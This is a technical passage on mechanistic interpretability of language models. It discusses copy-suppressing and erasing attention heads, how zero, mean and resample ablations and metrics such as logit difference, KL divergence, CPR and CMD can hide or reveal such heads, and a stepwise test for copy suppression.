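Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions. The replacement test supports only the narrower claim that L0H2 does not compute the answer from the prompt. A head that favoured "bottom" whatever the prompt could still make "bottom" more likely in the final prediction. The evidence that later heads cancel this preference comes from the 30 samples of ordinary text, where on average 39% of it remained.

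The study does not report the final logits on the four prompts with L0H2 removed. Removing the head entirely would not settle the question either, because other components may use its information about position. A better test would remove L0H2's output only from the final sum and from the values of the six erasing heads. If the erasure is complete, the gap between "bottom" and "top" should barely change.

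Zero and resample ablation usually give similar direct effects, but not for L0H2. This head writes nearly the same output on every prompt, so its direct effect is close to zero under resample ablation but equals its whole direct contribution under zero ablation.

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing heads on prompts with different correct answers. Suppose L0H2 always adds 0.3 (an invented number) to the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". Its apparent contribution to the correct answer is +0.3 when "bottom" is right and -0.3 when "top" is right, which averages to zero over an equal mix of these prompts. They also recommend combining projection with experiments that replace a component's output, which can also measure its indirect effects.

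### How erasure differs from copy suppression

In both cases, a later head writes against an earlier one, and the earlier head's projection overstates its net effect. But the later heads respond to different things:

| | L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | Erasing heads in GELU-4L |
|---|---|---|
| Main route of the earlier head's influence | Queries | Values |
| What the later head opposes | A predicted token that already appears in the text | L0H2's output, whichever tokens it favours |
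| If the earlier head lowers a token's logit | Little to suppress | Raises the logit again |
| Effect on the model's average loss | Lowers it | Not measured |

The third row follows from how the erasing heads work. With their attention fixed, the part of their output that depends on L0H2 reverses what L0H2 wrote, apart from the normalisation. If L0H2 raises "bottom" and lowers "top", the erasing heads lower "bottom" and raise "top". L10H7 lacks this symmetry because it mainly lowers tokens that the model is likely to copy.

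*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes "depletion" neurons. The weights of one such neuron, in layer 31 of the model studied, suggest that it pushes against "again" when the residual stream contains information both for and against that word, and toward "again" when the stream already points against it. The neuron acts on a particular token, as L10H7 does, but it shares with the erasing heads the ability to work in both directions without an earlier copy of the word.

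The most direct way to distinguish copy suppression from erasure is to change the later head's queries and values separately. L10H7 takes its values mainly from the earlier "Mary", while the Name Movers write at the end of the prompt. Subtracting the Name Movers' output from L10H7's values should therefore make little difference, whereas changing its queries redirects its attention. In GELU-4L, changing the values alone stopped most of the erasure. Janiak and colleagues did not change the queries, so L0H2 may also affect where the erasing heads attend.

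The same experiment could show whether erasure helps prediction. In the run where the layer 2 heads could not read L0H2 through their values, the researchers measured projection ratios but not the loss. If the loss rose in that run, one could also subtract L0H2's output just before the unembedding. If the loss then returned to normal, erasure mainly keeps L0H2's output from wrongly favoring words like "bottom" in the logits. If the loss stayed high, the leftover signal was probably disturbing later layers, as the memory-management explanation predicts.

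### Evidence from larger models

Dao and colleagues planned to look for the same behaviour in other models, but the 2024 version still covers one head in one small model. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these head-level experiments in a larger model, and the closest evidence is about whole layers.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For two outputs of equal length, this corresponds to a projection ratio of −0.2, or the removal of a fifth of the earlier output. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer's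 output opposed it more strongly. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain how GPT-2 Small's negative heads behave.

Patrawala and colleagues doubt that the erasure serves to free up space, because only one layer could use the information before it disappeared. L0H2's output, by contrast, survives all of layer 1. They suggest instead, without testing it, that each layer adds several possible interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. For the final "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million".

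Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, dispute this interpretation. They attribute most of the cancellation to gated MLP layers. Each neuron in these layers has a gate that controls how much of its input it passes on. With the usual activation functions, a closed gate still lets through a small negative amount, so a neuron that writes in roughly the direction it reads subtracts a little of that direction. Over many neurons, these subtractions add up and shrink whatever the MLP layer reads. In ten gated models, the next MLP layer removed between 15% and 46% of a random direction on average.

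If the next layer were removing particular mistakes, it should oppose what the previous layer wrote at the same token more than what it wrote at another token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found the reverse in all ten models, though the difference was often small. They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the leak from its gates. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers ended at +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with normal gates. The loss was higher without the leak (2.888 compared with 2.723), so the leak may be useful to a model that has learned to work with it.

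Leaking gates cannot explain the erasure of L0H2's output, because attention heads do the erasing and GELU-4L's MLP layers follow GPT-2's ungated design. But leaking gates could cause the same problem for projection in gated models, which may shrink an early component's output regardless of what it contains.

Oskin's results suggest that early contributions are unreliable in GPT-2's architecture too. In the model trained for that study, a vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the final layer, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Later layers may have erased the early vector, or they may have rotated it towards other directions. Rotation is plausible because a fixed linear map, mostly a rotation, accounted for about 74% of what a typical layer added to the residual stream.

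Oskin also removed the components with the largest direct contributions to a prediction, between 4 and 64 at a time. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of those components' total contribution as measured by projection. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair. Erasure could also explain it, since removing a signal leaves later components with less to erase, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

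Dam and Gopalakrishnan's comparison could also show how specific the erasing heads in GELU-4L are to L0H2's output. The test would add either L0H2's output from a distant position or a random vector of the same length to the heads' values, then measure how much of the added vector the heads cancel. If they cancelled the random vector just as strongly, they would be shrinking whatever they read, and L0H2's output would be only the most visible example.

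## Choosing an ablation and a metric that can detect a suppressing head

Resample ablation misses L0H2 in GELU-4L, but it usually reveals a copy-suppressing head because the head's output changes with the token the model is about to copy. But if the replacement output comes from a prompt with the same answer, the suppression remains and the head appears to do nothing.

### What each replacement removes

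Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head lowers the logit of every name by 1 and the logit of the name it attends to by a further 2. On the Mary and John prompt it attends to "Mary", so it contributes −3 to "Mary" and −1 to "John". If no later component responds, four replacements give these results:

| Replacement for the head's output | Rise in "Mary" logit | Rise in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
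| Zero | 3 | 2 |
| Mean over prompts with many different names | about 2 | about 2 |
| Mean over prompts where the answer is always "Mary" | 0 | 0 |
| Output on a prompt where the answer is "John" | 2 | 4 |

Replacing the head's output with its mean over many names removes almost all of the specific suppression of "Mary" but keeps the general suppression of names. Using the mean over "Mary" prompts instead keeps both. Using the output from a "John" prompt doubles the effect on the logit difference, as it probably did for L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium.

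Zero ablation also removes the general part, which may be why Wang and colleagues found it noisy. They calculated their replacement means separately for each sentence template, because a position that holds a name in one template may hold a verb in another. A mean across templates would have removed grammatical information along with the names.

The same issue arises when experimenters take replacement activations from a single altered prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that such an experiment finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, if the altered prompt swaps the order of "Mary" and "John" at the start but keeps "Mary" as the answer, a head that suppresses "Mary" should write nearly the same vector on both prompts.

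An unsuitable alteration can also make a helpful head look like a suppressor. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran GPT-2 Small on altered prompts and restored one head's normal output at a time. In some runs they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", and in others they added random noise to its embedding. L0H10, which normally helps the model notice that "John" is repeated, appeared to harm performance in the runs with noise but not in those with swapped names.

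Noise also disturbed the Name Movers. They normally put 58% of their attention on the right name, but with noise this fell to 26%, and 21% went to the first mention of the other name. L10H7 responds to the output of these heads, so an experiment with noise may not measure its normal behaviour. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names where possible, because the altered prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

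### The same heads under different metrics

The choice of metric can change which heads seem important. In the next invented example, the model knows only three tokens. "Mary" and "the" each have a logit of 2 and "John" has a logit of 0, which gives "Mary" and "the" probabilities of 47% each and "John" 6%. The table shows how each metric changes when an experimenter zero-ablates one of three heads (ablated value minus clean value):

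| What the head adds | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Loss if "Mary" follows | Loss if "the" follows | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to "Mary" | +1.0 | +24 points | −0.41 | +0.59 | 0.12 |
| −1.5 to both names | 0 | +27 points | −0.45 | +1.05 | 0.25 |
| −1.5 to "John" | −1.5 | −8 points | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.10 |

The head that lowers both names has no effect on the logit difference but the largest effect on the other metrics. The reverse is true of the head that lowers only "John". KL divergence is never negative, so it is similar for a head that lowers the right name and one that lowers the wrong name. The change in loss can be positive or negative, but for the first two heads its sign depends on which token comes next.

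Probability also has the weakness that it cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 3%. Restoring L11H10's normal output lowered this by 2.2 percentage points. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's, which here meant a fall of at least 2.7 points. L11H10 therefore missed the cutoff, although it removed most of the remaining probability.

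A stronger alteration made this worse. When they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.05% before they restored anything, so neither negative head could lower it noticeably. Logit difference still detected both heads. The metrics disagree because the same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Lowering a logit by 2 reduces a probability of 50% to 12%, but reduces 3% only to 0.4%.

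Both papers favour logit difference for finding the heads behind a specific choice, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and comparing them. They argue that logit difference suits transformers because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it, whatever the other components do. They note an exception for components whose output depends on the logit difference they read. A copy-suppressing head is close to this exception. Logit difference can measure the effect of removing such a head, but the effects of separate removals still won't be additive.

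Logit difference can also rise without any added support for the right answer. On an altered prompt, the model usually favours the answer to that prompt, which the experimenter counts as wrong. Anything that disrupts the model may then lower the wrong answer's logit and so raise the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

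### Floors, ceilings and a hook in the wrong place

Accuracy is an especially poor metric for finding negative heads. GPT-2 Small already ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the Mary and John sentences. Removing a suppressing head could raise that figure by at most 0.7 percentage points, however strong the suppression.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined such limits with two tasks. GPT-2 Small completed repeated sequences of four words 99.5% of the time but never got simple addition right. Accuracy cannot show further damage on the addition task because it is already 0%. On the repeated sequences, it can show a large loss of performance but not a change in confidence that leaves the top prediction the same. Huang ranked the heads by the log-probability of the right answer because it can move in both directions on both tasks.

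Huang also found a programming mistake that can invalidate an ablation. GPT-2's code places the results of a layer's 12 heads side by side, with 64 numbers per head, and multiplies them by one output matrix. Each of the 768 numbers that result can contain contributions from all 12 heads. Code that sets a block of 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication therefore removes a small part of every head instead of all of one head.

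Huang discovered this mistake in existing code and compared its results with those of a correct ablation. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. The same problem appeared in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. A simple check is to subtract the attention layer's ablated output from its clean output. Under zero ablation, the difference should equal the vector the chosen head normally adds to the residual stream.

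With the correct method, Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage on 100 of the repeated sequences and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind produced as large an average drop as the chosen five.

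The rankings of all 144 heads in the two halves of the data also had a rank correlation of 0.974, so the ranking hardly depends on which sequences Huang used. It might still change with a different replacement or kind of text, because both halves used zero ablation and the same type of sequence. The agreement also does not show that the five heads specialise in copying. Ablating them damaged copying more than addition, but ablating random heads produced at least as large a difference often enough that the evidence for specialisation was weak (p = 0.078), and it was weaker still with 500 examples (p = 0.274).

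Taking the top five heads of such a ranking would miss a suppressing head. Removing one should make the copied word more likely, which would put it at the bottom, so a search for negative heads would need to look at both ends of the list. In at least 5% of Huang's random sets, the average effect was −0.033 or lower, so removing some heads must have improved performance, but Huang does not discuss them.

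### Circuit search that discards negative heads

Automated circuit search can miss negative heads in a similar way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit may seem to explain all of a model's performance even though it contains only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. They call this an unsolved problem.

Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed an algorithm that tries cutting one connection at a time and discards it if the cut worsens the chosen metric by less than a threshold. If the aim is to maximise the logit difference, cutting a connection through which a head lowers the correct name's logit improves the metric, so the algorithm discards that connection. When they used this metric on GPT-2 Small, they found no Negative Name Movers at any threshold.

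KL divergence worked better because it counts a change in either direction. But the search found the negative heads only at a low threshold, where it kept 443 of the model's 32,923 connections. Some of these were connections to heads outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, such as L9H2 and L11H11. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was still far from ideal for this purpose.

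*MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scores circuits in two ways. Both start from faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit reproduces:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly as well as the model. The benchmark measures f for circuits of several sizes and averages over them:

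- CPR (circuit performance ratio) = average of f, where higher is better
- CMD (circuit-model distance) = average of |1 − f|, where 0 is best

Omitting negative heads can raise a circuit's f above 1. CPR rewards this, while CMD penalises performance that is too high as well as too low. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore suggests using CPR to find the components that make a model do well, and CMD to explain everything the model does on a task.

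CMD does not guarantee that a circuit will include the negative heads, though. The 26-head circuit for the Mary and John sentences has a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, while the same circuit without the two negative heads is 0.51 above it. CMD would rate these two circuits almost equally because it ignores the direction of the error. A CMD score alone, such as those that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports for Llama 3.1, therefore does not show whether a circuit leaves out suppression or support.

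CMD can even penalise a method for finding negative heads, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five heads contribute +2, +2, +1, +1 and −3 to a logit difference of 3. One method adds the helpful heads first, and the other adds the heads with the largest effects first, whatever their sign:

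| Heads in the circuit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, helpful heads first | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Logit difference, largest effects first | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The second method correctly identifies the −3 head as the most influential, but scores worse on both metrics. The problem may be milder for copy suppression than in this example, which assumes that the negative head always contributes −3. A copy-suppressing head would have little to suppress in a circuit that did not yet contain the copying heads.

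### Gemma heads with no direct contribution

So far, the difficulty has been measuring a head that clearly writes against a token. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found heads that affect the output without appearing in the projection at all. They studied worked solutions to mathematical problems in which a model's only calculation error was writing a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. They replayed each solution up to that sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's logit.

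In Gemma 3 27B, the late attention heads contributed almost nothing directly to the wrong sign's lead. On integration problems, the highest-ranked head, L60H4, contributed −0.01. But in 73 solutions not used to choose the heads, zero-ablating L60H4 raised the lead by 0.51 on average, and zero-ablating L60H5 lowered it by 0.45, so L60H4 opposes the wrong sign and L60H5 supports it. Neither ablation changed which sign the model preferred in any of the 73 solutions.

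Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act through later MLP layers. Path patching from each head to those layers would test this directly. Another explanation to rule out is an error in measuring a head's direct contribution. Gemma 3 normalises each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a projection that skipped this step could give the contribution the wrong size.

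Both effects were more than twice as large in the solutions that the researchers had used to choose the heads (+1.36 and −1.01), so reporting only those cases would have considerably overstated the effects.

The opposite happened in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. On integration problems, the attention head L36H33 directly contributed 3.99 to the wrong sign's lead, more than any MLP layer. Removing it lowered the lead by only 0.23, and by 0.04 when the researchers repeated the experiment. Later components must have made up for nearly all of the lost contribution, but these two measurements cannot show whether a suppressing head was involved.

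An experiment on Phi-4 also shows why an ablation effect needs a control. Five MLP layers had been identified as important on determinant problems. Removing the part of each layer's output that distinguishes plus from minus reduced the wrong sign's lead by 0.19, while doing the same to random sets of five layers reduced it by 2.70 on average. The 0.19 drop is therefore not evidence that the chosen layers matter, though it would look like weak evidence without the random baseline.

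### A test sequence

The steps below test whether a head is a copy suppressor. The experimenter should choose candidate heads on one part of the data and run the tests on another.

1. Project the head's output onto the vocabulary. Record its direct contribution to the right and wrong answers separately. A clearly negative contribution to a token that appeared earlier in the prompt makes the head a candidate. A contribution near zero does not rule out suppression through later components, as L60H4 shows.

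2. Ablate the head alone. Use the mean over prompts with many different answers, then repeat with outputs from individual prompts, and check that the code removes the head before the mixing step. If the head suppresses the right answer, that answer's logit should rise. Do the same with other heads from the same layer as a control.

3. Remove the copying heads in earlier layers, first by themselves and then together with the candidate. Use the same kind of replacement as before. The candidate's effect in the model without copiers is

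 E(candidate without copiers) = E(both) − E(copiers)

If a head suppresses what the copiers predict, this should be much closer to zero than the head's effect in the intact model, as it was for the negative heads in GPT-2 Small.

4. Compute the interaction, which equals the candidate's effect without the copiers minus its effect with them. A positive value means that the head suppresses the answer more when the copiers are present. The projection in step 1 distinguishes such a head from a backup head. To rule out an erasing head, replace the copiers' output in the candidate's queries and values separately, since copy suppression should depend mainly on the queries.

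5. Repeat the measurements on ordinary text, where the copied token is often wrong. Compare places where the model is about to predict an earlier token with places where that token is present but the model does not predict it. A copy suppressor should attend to the token and lower its logit mainly in the first group. Then measure the loss separately for correct and incorrect copies. Removing the head should lower the loss when the copy is correct and raise it when the copy is wrong, and the average over all the text shows whether the head helps the model overall.
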